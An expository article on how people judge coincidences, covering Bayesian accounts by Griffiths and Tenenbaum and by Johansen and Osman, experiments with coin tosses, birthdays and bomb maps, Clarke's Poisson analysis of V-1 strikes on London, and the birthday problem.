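If a coincidence is an event that suggests a cause other than chance, there is no need to choose which kind of event it belongs to. Four birthdays on 3 August are surprising because there might be a reason for them, such as a party for people born that day. A reason like that could produce a match on any date, so the relevant feature is that the birthdays are all on the same day. The 9-1-1 draw suggests that somebody rigged the lottery, which a draw of 7-2-3 would not. Fifteen heads in 23 tosses are only weak evidence of a biased coin.

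The limits of "not entirely untenable" are less clear. Someone who is sure that nobody rigged the draw, and that thoughts cannot move lottery balls, may still find the draw eerie. The matching piano notes are also a problem, because it is hard to think of a believable hypothesis that would make them likely. This kind of surprise also isn't enough to make an event a coincidence, since anyone who concludes that a person arranged Laplace's letters no longer considers their order a coincidence. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's formal definition deals with this by requiring a coincidence to support a rival hypothesis, but not strongly enough for people to accept it.

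Whether a result is surprising in this sense depends on both the result and the observer. Once the hypotheses are fixed, the probability of the result under each does not depend on anyone's feelings. But the hypotheses come from what people know, so someone who had never heard of Constantinople would have no reason to suspect that the letters were in a special order.

### A search that finds no cause

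Johansen and Osman define a coincidence as a surprising repetition of a pattern that seems unlikely to be chance, but that people attribute to chance because they have looked for a cause and found nothing more plausible. In their account, people go through three stages. They notice that events go together, look for a cause, and then decide between a cause and a coincidence.

In one example, someone drops a plate in the kitchen and then hears a loud bang outside. This may well seem a coincidence, but not on an artillery range, where bangs are common, or to someone who is always dropping plates. It also wouldn't seem a coincidence if the bang came first and startled the person into dropping the plate, because the cause would be obvious. An unexpected firecracker on its own is surprising, but it isn't a coincidence because it doesn't repeat anything.

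The definition is explicitly about an experience in the mind. Suppose a woman is thinking of an old friend when the friend phones. If she decides it was telepathy, she has not experienced a coincidence, but a sceptic who attributes the call to chance has. The definition describes the two people accurately but does not settle which of them is right about the call. Settling that requires an account of the event itself, such as Bhogal's or De Rizzo's.

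In *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning*, Johansen and Osman (2020) tested their definition on real coincidences from a diary study. In four experiments, people rated how coincidental and how surprising the events were, and how likely they were to be due to chance or to some cause. How strongly people favoured a cause over chance was an important predictor of the coincidence ratings but did not fully explain them. Johansen and Osman conclude that a sense of coincidence signals that an unknown cause may be at work and that it may be worth looking further. In *What are Coincidences?*, Melas and Salis (2023) use this research to assess the philosophical accounts.

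People may also stop looking for causes at different points. The moon and the sun appear almost exactly the same size from the Earth, the only place known to have life, which is why some solar eclipses are nearly perfect. Johansen and Osman describe believers who take this match as evidence of a deity, sceptics who put it down to chance, and a "curious enquirer" who is just as struck by it but considers more possible causes before deciding. By their definition, the match is a coincidence for the sceptic but not for the believer, and the enquirer has not yet decided.

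## Griffiths and Tenenbaum on coincidences as evidence

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007), in *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, define a coincidence as an event that supports an alternative to the causal theory people currently favour, but not necessarily by enough to make them accept it, because the alternative was improbable to begin with. Good's phrase "not entirely untenable" did not specify how believable the alternative has to be, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum replace it with the prior odds from Bayes' rule. In a typical coincidence, the likelihood ratio strongly favours the alternative, but the prior odds are strongly against it.

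Griffiths, whose 2004 dissertation contains an earlier version of the account, uses two cases to separate the evidence from the prior odds. In one, researchers inject pregnant rats with a chemical that may affect the sex of their young, and the first eight young are all male. In the other, a friend claims to have psychokinesis, the power to move things by thought, and a coin lands heads eight times in a row while she concentrates on it. Both results favour an influence over chance by about 28 to 1. But people would tend to believe that the chemical works, because it could plausibly affect the sex of rats, and to put the eight heads down to coincidence.

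The strength of a coincidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio alone. This is the randomness score with the sign reversed, so the less random a result looks, the stronger the coincidence.

### Mere coincidences, suspicious coincidences and evidence

Griffiths divides the range of posterior odds into three regions. If the odds still clearly favour the current theory, the event is a mere coincidence. If they are close to even, it is a suspicious coincidence, which people can neither dismiss nor accept and may want to investigate. If they clearly favour the alternative, people no longer call the event a coincidence and treat it as evidence.

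Griffiths estimated that the median student in one group at Stanford gave psychokinesis a prior probability of 1 in 2,500. For this student, eight heads in a row are a mere coincidence, because the odds are still 88 to 1 against the friend having psychokinesis. Sixteen heads in a row favour an influence by 3,855 to 1, which brings the posterior odds to about 1.5 to 1 in its favour and makes the result suspicious. After 90 heads in a row, some kind of influence would be practically certain.

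The same event can seem a coincidence to one person and evidence of a connection to another. In Conan Doyle's story *The Adventure of the Second Stain*, Watson calls a murder "an amazing coincidence", while Holmes is sure that it is connected to their case. They may have different prior odds of a connection, or they may disagree about how likely the murder was without one.

### Seventy heads in 100 tosses

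The likelihood ratio requires the probability of the result under each hypothesis. If only chance is at work, the probability of k heads in n tosses is C(n,k) / 2ⁿ, where C(n,k) is the number of sequences of n tosses with k heads.

If someone is influencing the coin, the probability depends on how strong the influence is. Griffiths makes the same assumption as the 2001 model of randomness, that every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Every total from 0 to n heads then has a probability of 1/(n + 1).

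To see why, imagine drawing n + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the coin's chance of heads. Each later number stands for a toss, which lands heads if the number is smaller than the first. The total number of heads is therefore set by the first number's rank among all n + 1. Every rank is equally likely, so every total is too.

Dividing one probability by the other gives

likelihood ratio (influence to chance) = 2ⁿ / [C(n,k) × (n + 1)]

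The order of the heads and tails makes no difference, because specifying the order divides both probabilities by C(n,k).

The probability of 70 heads in 100 tosses is about 1 in 43,000 under chance and 1 in 101 under an influence of unknown strength, so the likelihood ratio is about 427 to 1 in favour of an influence. The assumption about strength has a modest effect on this ratio, which would be about twice as large if the influence could only make heads more likely.

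The formula also explains why Schlesinger's definition of a coincidence, an event of an improbable kind, often gives sensible answers, because a small probability of getting k heads by chance makes the ratio large. But the formula also divides by n + 1, because longer sequences have more possible totals. Getting 15 heads in 23 tosses is less probable by chance than getting four in four, but it favours chance by 1.4 to 1, while four in four favours an influence by 3.2 to 1.

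For a student who gives psychokinesis a prior probability of 0.0004, 70 heads still leave the odds at nearly 6 to 1 against it. The median prior that a drug affected the sex of rats was 0.23, and 70 males out of 100 raise the odds to 128 to 1 in favour of an effect.

### Psychics and rats

Griffiths tested the definition by giving 101 Stanford undergraduates the same numbers with one of two stories. In one, scientists tossed a fair coin 100 times in front of each of eight people who claimed to have psychokinesis. In the other, they tested eight drugs intended to affect the sex of rats and recorded the sex of 100 baby rats for each drug. The number of heads or males was 47, 51, 55, 59, 63, 70, 87 or 99. The next table applies the formula to these results, using the median priors.

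| Heads or males in 100 | Likelihood ratio, influence to chance | Probability of psychokinesis (prior 0.0004) | Probability that the drug works (prior 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 0.15 | 0.006% | 4% |
| 51 | 0.13 | 0.005% | 4% |
| 55 | 0.20 | 0.008% | 6% |
| 59 | 0.62 | 0.02% | 16% |
| 63 | 3.7 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 70 | 427 | 15% | 99% |
| 87 | 1.8 trillion | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 99 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | almost 100% | almost 100% |

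For each story, some students rated how likely it was that the person had psychic powers or that the drug worked, on a scale from 1 to 10. The others decided whether each result was "just a coincidence" or "compelling evidence". As the numbers rose, the ratings went up and fewer students chose "just a coincidence", but both changes happened at higher numbers for psychokinesis than for the drugs. The average rating of a result had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of students who called it a coincidence, even though different students gave the two sets of answers.

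A definition based only on how improbable a result is under chance cannot explain the difference between the stories, because the numbers were the same in both. The students must have taken into account how plausible each influence was.

The experiment tests when people move from calling an event a coincidence to calling it compelling evidence, but not how they distinguish a coincidence from an unremarkable event. Students who saw 47 heads in 100 tosses had to choose between "just a coincidence" and "compelling evidence". But 47 heads are not a coincidence in the everyday sense, and they are not one by Griffiths's definition either, because they favour chance by nearly 7 to 1.

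The estimates of the priors are also rough. Griffiths calculated them from students' answers by assuming the students followed Bayes' rule. The median priors from the ratings were 0.0011 for psychokinesis and 0.20 for the drugs, close to the 0.0004 and 0.23 from the choices. But the results jump from 70 heads to 87. A student who called 70 heads a coincidence and 87 heads evidence could have had prior odds against psychokinesis anywhere between 427 to 1 and 1.8 trillion to 1.

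Another result does not fit the median priors. On average, students responded the same way to 87 heads as to 63 males. By the formula, the median student should have been practically certain of psychokinesis after 87 heads but undecided about the drug after 63 males. Some students must have considered psychokinesis far less likely than the median student did, or given the evidence less than its full weight. Griffiths found some sign of underweighting, since the students' most extreme ratings were less extreme than the model's.

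### Birthdays at a party

In another experiment, Griffiths tested whether the likelihood ratio predicts how strong a coincidence seems. Ninety-three undergraduates imagined meeting several groups of people and learning their birthdays. They rated 14 lists of two to eight dates on a scale from 1 ("Very small (or no) coincidence") to 10 ("Very big coincidence").

Under the chance hypothesis, the guests' birthdays have nothing to do with why they are there, so each date has probability 1/365. Under the rival hypothesis, some guests are there because their birthdays pass a filter, such as "3 August" or "any day in January". The others are there for unrelated reasons, so a list of birthdays can support a filter even if some of the dates don't match.

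A narrow filter gains more support from a match than a broad one. If half the guests have to pass a filter that allows only 3 August, the probability that a particular guest was born on that day is a little over one half, or 183 times the probability under chance. A filter that allows all 31 days of January spreads its probability over 31 dates, so each January birthday is only 6.4 times as probable as under chance. The ratio for a whole list is the product of the ratios for its guests. The table shows the result for three of the lists under the same assumption.

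| Birthdays | Dates the filter allows | Factor for each guest | Likelihood ratio for the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four on 3 August | 1 | 183 | 1.1 billion |
| 17 January, 17 April, 17 June, 17 November | 12 | 15.7 | 61,000 |
| 2, 13, 21 and 30 January | 31 | 6.4 | 1,700 |

The students put these lists in the same order. Each guest whose birthday doesn't match only halves the ratio, so four matching birthdays among eight guests are still a strong coincidence.

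The filter isn't specified in advance, so the model averages over 11,358 possible filters: single days, pairs of neighbouring days, calendar months, days of the month (such as the 17th), and 10,585 intervals of 3 to 31 days. The model gives all the intervals together only as much weight as one of the other filters, on the assumption that people rarely think of a period such as 27 June to 3 July as a pattern.

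The model's ranking of the 14 lists had a rank correlation of 0.921 with the students' ratings. Griffiths then removed parts of the model to find out how much each one mattered.

| Version of the model | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.921 |
| Every filter has equal weight | 0.776 |
| Size of the filter ignored | 0.12 |
| Both changes | 0.099 |

When the model ignored the size of the filter, it rated four people born on 3 August as no more coincidental than four people born in January, and its predictions became almost useless. The version with equal weights had a milder problem. It rated four birthdays within one week (27 June, 29 June, 1 July and 2 July) as a stronger coincidence than four birthdays on the 17th, because a week has only seven dates and a year has twelve 17ths. The students considered the two lists about equally coincidental.

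The ratings therefore depend on how specific and natural each pattern is, as well as on which patterns are plausible. However, Griffiths chose the patterns and their weights, and designed most of the lists to illustrate those patterns. A harder test would use lists with patterns that he had not thought of.

The experiment included such a test by accident. Four of the lists contained two, four, six or eight unrelated birthdays. The model predicts that the longer of these lists are less coincidental, because each unrelated birthday adds evidence for chance, but the students rated them as more coincidental.

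To find out why, Griffiths showed eight of the lists to another 73 undergraduates and asked for reasons. Forty-nine found no pattern in the unrelated dates, one had the same birthday as someone on a list, and 23 noticed that the dates were suspiciously evenly spaced, with no two in the same month. The 23 were right, because Griffiths had chosen each date from a different month, and eight people picked at random all have birthdays in different months less than 5% of the time.

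Griffiths suggests that a more elaborate set of filters could include even spacing, though this would make the model more complicated. Even spacing would need a different kind of rule, because the existing filters judge each guest's birthday separately and spacing is a property of the whole list. The explanation is also incomplete, since fewer than a third of the students mentioned the spacing. Even so, the misfit is a reason to think that people look for causes of unexpected order in general, including patterns that a researcher has not listed.

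### Coincidences from diaries

Dates and coin tosses have known probabilities, but most real coincidences do not. Johansen and Osman therefore asked 25 students to keep a diary of coincidences for five weeks and used 97 of the entries in four experiments. One diarist noticed a blond man of the same age in a New Zealand restaurant and later met him at a gym in Guildford, England. Another woke up at the weekend at almost exactly the time the alarm went off on weekdays. Other students rated how coincidental the events were from 1 to 100. They typically rated meeting the blond man highest and the weekend waking lowest, presumably because habit explains the waking.

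In the first experiment, 33 students rated how coincidental each event was and how likely it was to be due to chance or to a causal connection. The more they attributed an event to chance, the more coincidental they found it (a correlation of 0.90 for average ratings). The ratio between the two explanations, which corresponds to the posterior odds, accounted for 70% of the variation in the average ratings but only about a quarter of the variation in individual students' ratings.

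This fits Griffiths and Tenenbaum's definition, under which an event stops being a coincidence once people accept a cause for it. But an event that people attribute to chance may be a striking coincidence or no coincidence at all, and the posterior odds do not distinguish these cases.

In the second experiment, 40 students also rated how likely each event would be if they knew it was due to chance, and if they knew it was due to a cause. As the definition requires, most of the events were more probable if there was a cause, but the students' answers implied that a cause was improbable beforehand. The most coincidental events were those that seemed unlikely to happen by chance but that the students still attributed to chance.

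The third experiment, with 50 students, challenges the account more. Surprise correlated at 0.90 with how coincidental an event seemed. The likelihood ratio, which should measure the strength of a coincidence, accounted for only 11% of the variation in surprise, and in the wrong direction. Surprise depended much more on whether an event seemed improbable under both explanations.

Johansen and Osman call this property data surprise, the odds that the known explanations, weighted by their prior probabilities, would not have produced the event. In the fourth experiment, with 22 students, data surprise accounted for 72% of the variation in the average ratings of coincidence, the posterior odds for 59%, and the two together for 75%. For individual students, the figures were 31%, 20% and 35%.

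Johansen and Osman attribute the result to a limitation of ratios. A cause can be ten times as probable as chance when their probabilities are 80% and 8%, but also when both probabilities are tiny. Two tiny probabilities suggest that the right explanation is one nobody has considered.

The criticism applies most clearly when the rival hypothesis is specific. In the coin and birthday models, the rival hypothesis covers many possibilities, such as every degree of bias or thousands of filters. Someone who meets the same stranger in two countries may have no particular rival hypothesis in mind, which makes it hard to say what the likelihood ratio should be.

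The ratings also limit how strongly the experiments count against the likelihood ratio. The students had to imagine that some unspecified cause connected the events. The scale stopped at 1, so they could not rate one event's chance as one in a thousand and another's as one in a million. This would compress the differences between the most remarkable events, where the likelihood ratio should matter most.

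### Halley's comet and Jung's synchronicity

In 1695 Edmond Halley was calculating the orbits of comets for Newton's *Principia* when he noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed very similar paths, at intervals of about 76 years. The similarity would be a remarkable coincidence if these were three different comets, but expected if they were one comet on a closed orbit. Halley concluded that a single comet had appeared three times and predicted that it would return around 1758. It came back in December of that year.

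Halley had only three observations, too few for a statistical test to give a significant result, but his prior knowledge made up for this. Newton's theory allowed comets to travel in ellipses, so a returning comet was a reasonable hypothesis even though nobody had identified one.

Griffiths argues that coincidences are unavoidable in discoveries of this kind. An accepted theory makes its rivals improbable, so overturning it requires data that strongly favour a hypothesis with low prior odds. Such data are a coincidence until there are enough of them to change people's minds. Griffiths compares this process with the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which scientists at first overlook results their theory does not explain, later recognise them as anomalies, and finally adopt a new theory that predicts them.

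The same reasoning explains why most coincidences mislead. If the accepted theory is right, data that favour a rival theory can only arise by chance. Adults today have a fairly accurate idea of how the world works, so most of the coincidences they notice are false alarms. The causes that coincidences do suggest are often supernatural, because people's beliefs already include the ordinary ones.

The psychiatrist Carl Jung took his coincidences as evidence that events could be connected by synchronicity, a principle "equal in rank to causality as a principle of explanation". These coincidences included an unexplained explosion during a conversation with Freud, a scarab beetle that appeared while a patient was describing a dream about a scarab, and a long series of encounters with fish. Many people have had similar experiences without reaching Jung's conclusion, and Griffiths suggests that the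 difference may come from their prior beliefs.

Two people who agree that some events favour an unknown force by 427 to 1 can still disagree about whether it exists, because their priors differ. If one gave the force a prior probability of one in ten, that person now believes in it at odds of 47 to 1, while the other, who gave it one in 10,000, still rejects it at 23 to 1.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that most false beliefs drawn from coincidences arise because people overestimate how plausible new kinds of cause are. They argue that the errors probably lie in people's priors, since the experiments with birthday lists and maps of bomb sites indicate that people judge the strength of the evidence well.

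The argument has two weaknesses. A high rank correlation shows that people put coincidences in the right order, but someone who overestimated every likelihood ratio a thousandfold would produce the same order. The students also saw complete lists of dates, while Jung selected his examples from a lifetime of experience. A person who ignores how many other events could have seemed meaningful underestimates how likely a match is by chance, which is an error about the evidence, not the prior. No experiment in the dissertation compares people's priors with a correct value, so the location of the error is plausibly inferred, not measured.

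Halley's hypothesis is also easier to test than Jung's. A comet either returns on time or does not, but it is hard to design an experiment that would rule out synchronicity. A coincidence that nobody can investigate may stay suspicious indefinitely, and someone who gave the hypothesis a high prior has no new evidence to correct it.

### Infants and unexpected samples

Griffiths suggests that adults may be too ready to believe in new causes because they keep a habit that served them well as children. Young children know little about how the world works, so a coincidence is much more likely to reveal a real cause to them than to an adult, and they should pay close attention to such events.

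Sim and Xu (2013), in *Infants' Early Understanding of Coincidences*, tested whether infants understand coincidences. Twenty eight-month-olds watched an experimenter shake a box of six differently coloured balls, let one fall out, and put it back, four times in all. Hidden compartments controlled which balls fell out. In one trial all four were the same colour, and in the other all four were different. If the draws were random, any exact sequence of four colours would have the same probability, 1 in 1,296.

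The infants looked for an average of 13.7 seconds after four balls of the same colour and 10.2 seconds after four of different colours. Another 20 infants saw the experimenter take the balls out of a pocket, and they looked longer at the different colours (16.0 seconds, compared with 10.1). The first group's response therefore depended on the balls seeming to come at random from a mixed box, and was not simply an attraction to repetition.

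In a second experiment, 15 infants aged 13 months watched one box produce four balls of the same colour and another produce four different colours. They then played with the first box for an average of 25 seconds and the second for 7. The difference was only just significant, and the times varied widely between infants. However, Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a later study by Sim and Xu in which 13-month-olds again spent more time exploring a box that had produced a surprising sample.

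*Cognitive development. Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015) reports that 11-month-olds learned more about objects that had violated their expectations and sought more information about them. According to Perez and Feigenson, infants who saw an object apparently pass through a wall mostly chose to explore that object.

These results support the claim that surprising events prompt children to investigate, but not yet the claim that infants compare explanations. Sim and Xu acknowledge that the infants may simply have thought that four yellow balls were less probable than four different colours. The infants could also have been reacting to the kind of result, since four balls of the same colour come up by chance about once in 216 attempts, while four different colours come up more than a quarter of the time. Infants would look longer at the repeated colour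 whether they were responding to the likelihood ratio or to an improbable kind of result, and the experiments did not include a case in which these two explanations make different predictions.

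## Clusters on a map: the bombing of London

Between June 1944 and March 1945, Germany launched 10,386 V-1 flying bombs at Britain, and 2,420 hit London, according to Evans and Delaney's *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*. A V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that carried nearly a tonne of explosive. Many Londoners believed that the bombs were landing in clusters, with an unusual number in the poorer districts. After the war R. D. Clarke, an actuary at the Prudential Assurance Company, published a test for such clustering. His result became a standard example of people seeing patterns in chance events, although it covers only part of London.

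### Why random points form clumps

Points placed independently form clumps for much the same reason that coin tosses contain runs. If bombs fall at random, where one lands does not depend on where the earlier ones fell, so a street that has already been hit is no less likely to be hit again. An even spread would require each bomb to be less likely to land near earlier hits, just as a sequence that alternates too often requires each toss to be less likely to repeat the previous outcome.

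Dividing the map into equal squares shows how much clumping to expect by chance. Clarke counted 537 bombs across 576 squares. If each bomb is independently and equally likely to hit any square, it misses a particular one with probability 575/576, and all 537 bombs miss that square with probability (575/576)⁵³⁷, or about 0.39. So about 39% of the squares should have no hits, even though there are nearly as many bombs as squares.

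The Poisson distribution gives the probabilities for every number of hits. It applies when there are many independent events, each with a small chance of happening in a particular place. If the average number of hits per square is λ, the probability of exactly k hits is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Here λ is 537/576, or about 0.932. The expected number of empty squares is 576 × e^(−0.932), or 226.74. Multiplying this by λ gives 211.39 squares with one hit, multiplying that by λ/2 gives 98.54 with two, and multiplying again by λ/3 gives 30.62 with three.

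By this calculation, chance alone should put three or more bombs on each of about 39 squares. These squares make up only 7% of the area but receive nearly a quarter of the bombs, and they would look like clusters on a map.

### Clarke's calculation

Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, chose 144 square kilometres of south London, divided them into squares 500 metres across, and counted the hits in each.

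| Hits in the square | Expected number of squares | Actual number of squares | (Actual − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 226.74 | 229 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 211.39 | 211 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 98.54 | 93 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 30.62 | 35 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 7.14 | 7 | 0.00 |
| 5 or more | 1.57 | 1 | 0.21 |

Clustering would have produced too many squares with no hits or with several, and too few in between. The last column measures the misfit in each row, and its total, 1.17, is the chi-squared statistic. If the bombs fell at random, the total would be at least this large 88% of the time. Clarke concluded that the close fit "lends no support to the clustering hypothesis".

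Clarke deliberately chose an area where the average density of hits was nearly constant, so his test cannot show whether some parts of London were hit more than others. The table also does not record where the squares are. If someone rearranged the map so that all 43 squares with three or more hits lay side by side, the table would stay the same.

The test could miss even large differences in how heavily parts of the area were hit. Suppose that one half had received 50% more bombs than the other, 322 against 215. The expected numbers of squares would then be about 231, 207, 97, 31, 8 and 2. Clarke's numbers fit these almost as well, with a total of 1.24, although counting the bombs in each half would reveal the difference. The size of the squares also matters, because the test cannot detect bombs bunched within a single street if each square still has a typical number of hits.

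### London as a whole

Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, repeated the calculation using impact sites from wartime bomb damage maps. Clarke had not recorded the exact boundaries of his area, so they chose a rectangle of the same size in a similar part of London. It contained 532 hits, and the Poisson distribution again fitted well.

They then placed 1,000 circles at random over the County of London, the inner part of the city, and counted the hits in each. Each circle had the same area as one of Clarke's squares. More circles than expected were empty (496 against 467) or had three or more hits (59 against 42), and fewer had exactly one hit (319 against 356). Clarke had said that clustering would produce this pattern.

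The strength of this evidence is harder to judge. Shaw and Shaw's article gave a probability of 0.02 that chance alone would produce a misfit at least this large, but they got about 0.15 when they reran the analysis with new circles. Another 100 runs gave probabilities from very small to quite large. The rerun also treated the expected numbers as a second set of observations, which makes the fit look better than it is. Clarke's method gives about 0.001 for the same counts. However, many of the circles overlap, so their counts are not independent and none of these probabilities is reliable.

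Evans and Delaney's figures for the whole of London are more direct evidence that the hits were clustered. The County of London made up 16% of the London Civil Defence Region, the area covered by the wartime authority, but received 40% of the hits. The density of hits fell steadily with distance from Tower Bridge. Within the county, boroughs south of the Thames had 3.8 hits per square kilometre and those to the north had 2.4.

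This is what one would expect from an inaccurate weapon aimed at the centre of a city. Shaw (2019) explains in *A Sort of Inverse Square Law* that the V-1's engine cut out at a distance calculated to correspond roughly to Tower Bridge. Evans and Delaney estimate that only half of the bombs that reached London landed within 12.5 kilometres of the bridge, and that the average point of impact was 5.6 kilometres south of it. Such errors produce a broad concentration of hits but little clustering from one street to the next. They also make it very unlikely that the Germans could have singled out poor districts, even if some of those districts suffered more than others.

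*Double cross* describes a similar test of where V-2 rockets fell after Germany began firing them at London in September 1944. Across a much larger area than Clarke's, the hits departed significantly from the Poisson distribution. That distribution requires the risk to be the same everywhere, which is unlikely when someone is aiming at a target.

### Snow's pump and the painted target

Ninety years earlier, a cluster on a map of London had led to the discovery of a real cause. In late August 1854, cholera broke out in Soho and killed more than 500 people in a fortnight, most of them within 250 yards of the pump on Broad Street. The doctor John Snow, who had been arguing that bad air did not spread cholera, suspected the pump but found little sign of contamination in its water. He then collected the locations of the cases and found that they clustered tightly around the pump. The authorities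 removed the pump handle, and the outbreak spread no further. Griffiths contrasts this discovery with the bombing to show that noticing a cluster can lead people to a real cause or to a false belief.

The end of the outbreak is weak evidence by itself, since epidemics also subside without intervention. The location of the cluster is much stronger evidence, because Snow suspected the pump before he mapped the cases. He could test whether the deaths were concentrated around it, instead of looking at the map first and then choosing the most crowded place.

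Clarke's table lists one square with five or more hits, and the total of 537 bombs implies that it had exactly seven. For a square chosen in advance, the probability of seven or more hits is about 1 in 18,500, but the probability that at least one of the 576 squares has that many is about 3%. The chance is greater still without a fixed grid, because an observer can move the boundary to enclose as many hits as possible.

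According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, epidemiologists call this mistake the Texas sharpshooter fallacy. The name refers to a joke about a man who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

Niles, Illinois, had an apparent cluster of leukaemia cases between 1956 and 1960, which researchers investigated. *Computing the distribution of the maximum in balls-and-boxes problems* treats cases of a disease as balls and communities as boxes, and calculates how many balls the fullest box is likely to contain. The number of cases was unusual for Niles, but the calculation showed that some community of that size in the country was very likely to have as many within five years. A cluster in Churchill County, Nevada, was extremely unusual even by this calculation. The method can identify clusters that deserve investigation, but it cannot show what caused them or whether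 the disease is infectious.

### A shared target and scattered bombs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum modeled the choice between targeting and chance. Under the chance hypothesis, each bomb is equally likely to land anywhere on the map. Under the rival hypothesis, some bombs share a target and land around it in a bell-shaped spread, while the rest are scattered at random. As with birthdays, the likelihood ratio measures the strength of the coincidence.

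The basic map in their experiments was a square of 10 by 10 units with 50 dots. Each dot had a 30% chance of belonging to the cluster, and the standard deviation of the errors was about 0.7 units in each direction. With these values, a bomb exactly on the target is about ten times as probable under the shared-target hypothesis as under chance, while a bomb far from the target is 0.7 times as probable. If the position of the target is known, multiplying the ratios for all the bombs gives the ratio for the whole map.

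When the target's position is unknown, the model averages over every place it could be. For a map like the basic one, this lowers the ratio roughly a hundredfold, because most of the possible positions fit the dots badly. The averaging guards against the sharpshooter's mistake. Snow needed it much less, since he already suspected a particular pump.

Griffiths showed 235 Stanford students 12 maps and told them that the bombs had been equally likely to fall anywhere in London. The students rated how big a coincidence each pattern was, from 1 to 10. Nine maps contained a cluster. One was the basic map, and each of the other eight differed from it in one respect: the number of dots (20 or 200), the share of dots in the cluster (10% or 50%), the cluster's position or its spread. The remaining three maps had 50 dots scattered at random.

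The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the model's predictions. The number of dots, the share in the cluster and the cluster's spread significantly affected the ratings, but its position did not. The predictions fit worst for the tightest cluster, which the students rated as less of a coincidence than the model predicted. Griffiths suggests that overlapping dots made it hard to see how many there were.

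Griffiths and colleagues later gave the same 12 maps to 118 undergraduates and asked how random each one looked. The model's predictions are the same as before with the sign reversed, since the randomness score is the opposite of coincidence strength. The rank correlation between the predictions and the ratings was only 0.769. The model predicts that ratings depend on the number of dots, but the number made no clear difference.

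Griffiths and colleagues offer two explanations. The students rated all the clustered maps low for randomness, which may have left little room for the number of dots to lower the ratings further. Or people may see a cluster as a single group and misjudge how many dots it contains. The number of dots did affect the coincidence ratings of the same maps, which favours the first explanation. But the two groups had different instructions, so the comparison is not conclusive.

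After a transformation that compresses large values, the model's scores also had a linear correlation of 0.951 with the randomness ratings. But the transformation was so strong that it turned scores of 1 and 100 into 1 and 1.26, so the correlation mainly reflects the difference between maps with a cluster and maps without one. The equivalent transformation for the coincidence ratings was much milder and gave a correlation of 0.981.

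The average ratings of coincidence and randomness had a correlation of −0.96, although they came from different students. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's definitions predict this strong negative correlation, but it would also be expected if people judged how crowded the densest part of a map looked, and called crowded maps coincidental and uncrowded ones random.

The experiments also do little to explain why Londoners saw clusters in random hits, because nine of the 12 maps contained a real cluster. Only the three scattered maps resemble the area that Clarke studied, and the students generally distinguished them from the others. Falk's experiment with black and white grids is better evidence that people see clusters in chance patterns.

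Londoners also experienced the bombing at first hand. R. V. Jones, the head of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, ran out of his office when a V-1 hit a nearby chapel and killed 121 people. Shaw quotes Jones's later remark that the effect of a bomb on people follows "a sort of inverse square law", so that nearby bombs matter far more than the rest. Someone who judged the pattern by the closest hits would be relying on a very uneven sample of the bombs.

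## How many opportunities there were for a coincidence

Someone who searches a whole map for a crowded square has hundreds of chances to find one. Daily life offers far more chances for a coincidence, because any two people, dates, names or places might match, and nobody decides in advance which matches would count. An event that is very unlikely on any one occasion can be almost certain to happen eventually. To judge how remarkable a coincidence is, we need some idea of how many chances there were for it, or something equally striking, to happen.

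### Twenty-three people and 253 pairs

The standard example is the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room for an even chance that at least two share a birthday. Richard von Mises raised it in 1932, according to *The matching, birthday and the strong birthday problem* (DasGupta, 2005). The answer is 23, which is enough because the chance of a match depends on the number of pairs of people. It seems too small because 23 people have at most 23 of the 365 possible birthdays.

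Each of the 23 people forms a pair with each of the 22 others, and counting every pair once gives 23 × 22 / 2 = 253. If all dates are equally likely, any one pair fails to match with probability 364/365. The chance that all 253 pairs fail is about

(364/365)²⁵³ ≈ 0.4995

so the chance of at least one match is just over 50%. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, which is not quite true. If Ann shares a birthday with Bob and Bob shares one with Carol, Ann and Carol must match too. For the exact answer, imagine people entering the room one at a time. The second must avoid one date, the third must avoid two, and so on, which gives 364/365 × 363/365 × … × 343/365 = 0.4927. The chance of a match is therefore 50.7%. It rises to 97% for 50 people.

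A person in the room who looks only for someone with their own birthday is checking 22 of the 253 pairs and has a 6% chance of finding a match. For an even chance, that person would need to meet 253 others. This equals the number of pairs in the room because an even chance takes about 253 comparisons when each has a 1 in 365 chance of matching.

Two football teams and a referee make 23 people, so about half of all matches should have a shared birthday on the pitch. The mathematics site WhyDoMath reports that six of ten Premier League matches played on 19 April 1997 did. Real birthdays are not spread evenly over the year. *Birthday Surprises* (Peterson, 1998) reports that daily births in the United States between 1978 and 1987 ranged from about 5% below average in January to 7% above it in September. Unevenness makes shared birthdays more likely, but variation this small hardly changes the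 probability.

### The square-root rule

The same reasoning works for any number of equally likely categories. With n people there are about n²/2 pairs, and with k categories each pair matches with probability 1/k. The chance of no match is then about e^(−n²/2k), which equals one half when

n = √(2k × ln 2) ≈ 1.2√k

With 365 possible birthdays, a group needs about 1.2√365, or 23, people for an even chance that two share a birthday. Replacing 1.2 with 2.5 gives 48, the number needed for a 95% chance. If a match is a hundred times less likely for each pair, the group needs only ten times as many people for the same overall chance.

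In their 1989 paper, Diaconis and Mosteller extended the rule to near matches, because people are also struck by birthdays a day apart. If birthdays within d days of each other count, each pair has 2d + 1 ways to match instead of one, and the number of people needed falls to about 1.2√(k / (2d + 1)). Triple matches are much less likely. Twenty-three people form 1,771 groups of three, but each group has only a 1 in 133,225 chance of sharing one birthday, so the chance of a triple is 1.3%.

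| Match | Number needed for an even chance |
|---|---|
| Two people with the same birthday | 23 people |
| Two people with birthdays at most a day apart | 14 people |
| Two people with birthdays at most a week apart | 7 people |
| Three people with the same birthday | 88 people |
| Three people born on the same day of the month | 18 people |
| Two couples in which the husbands share a birthday and so do the wives | 431 couples |

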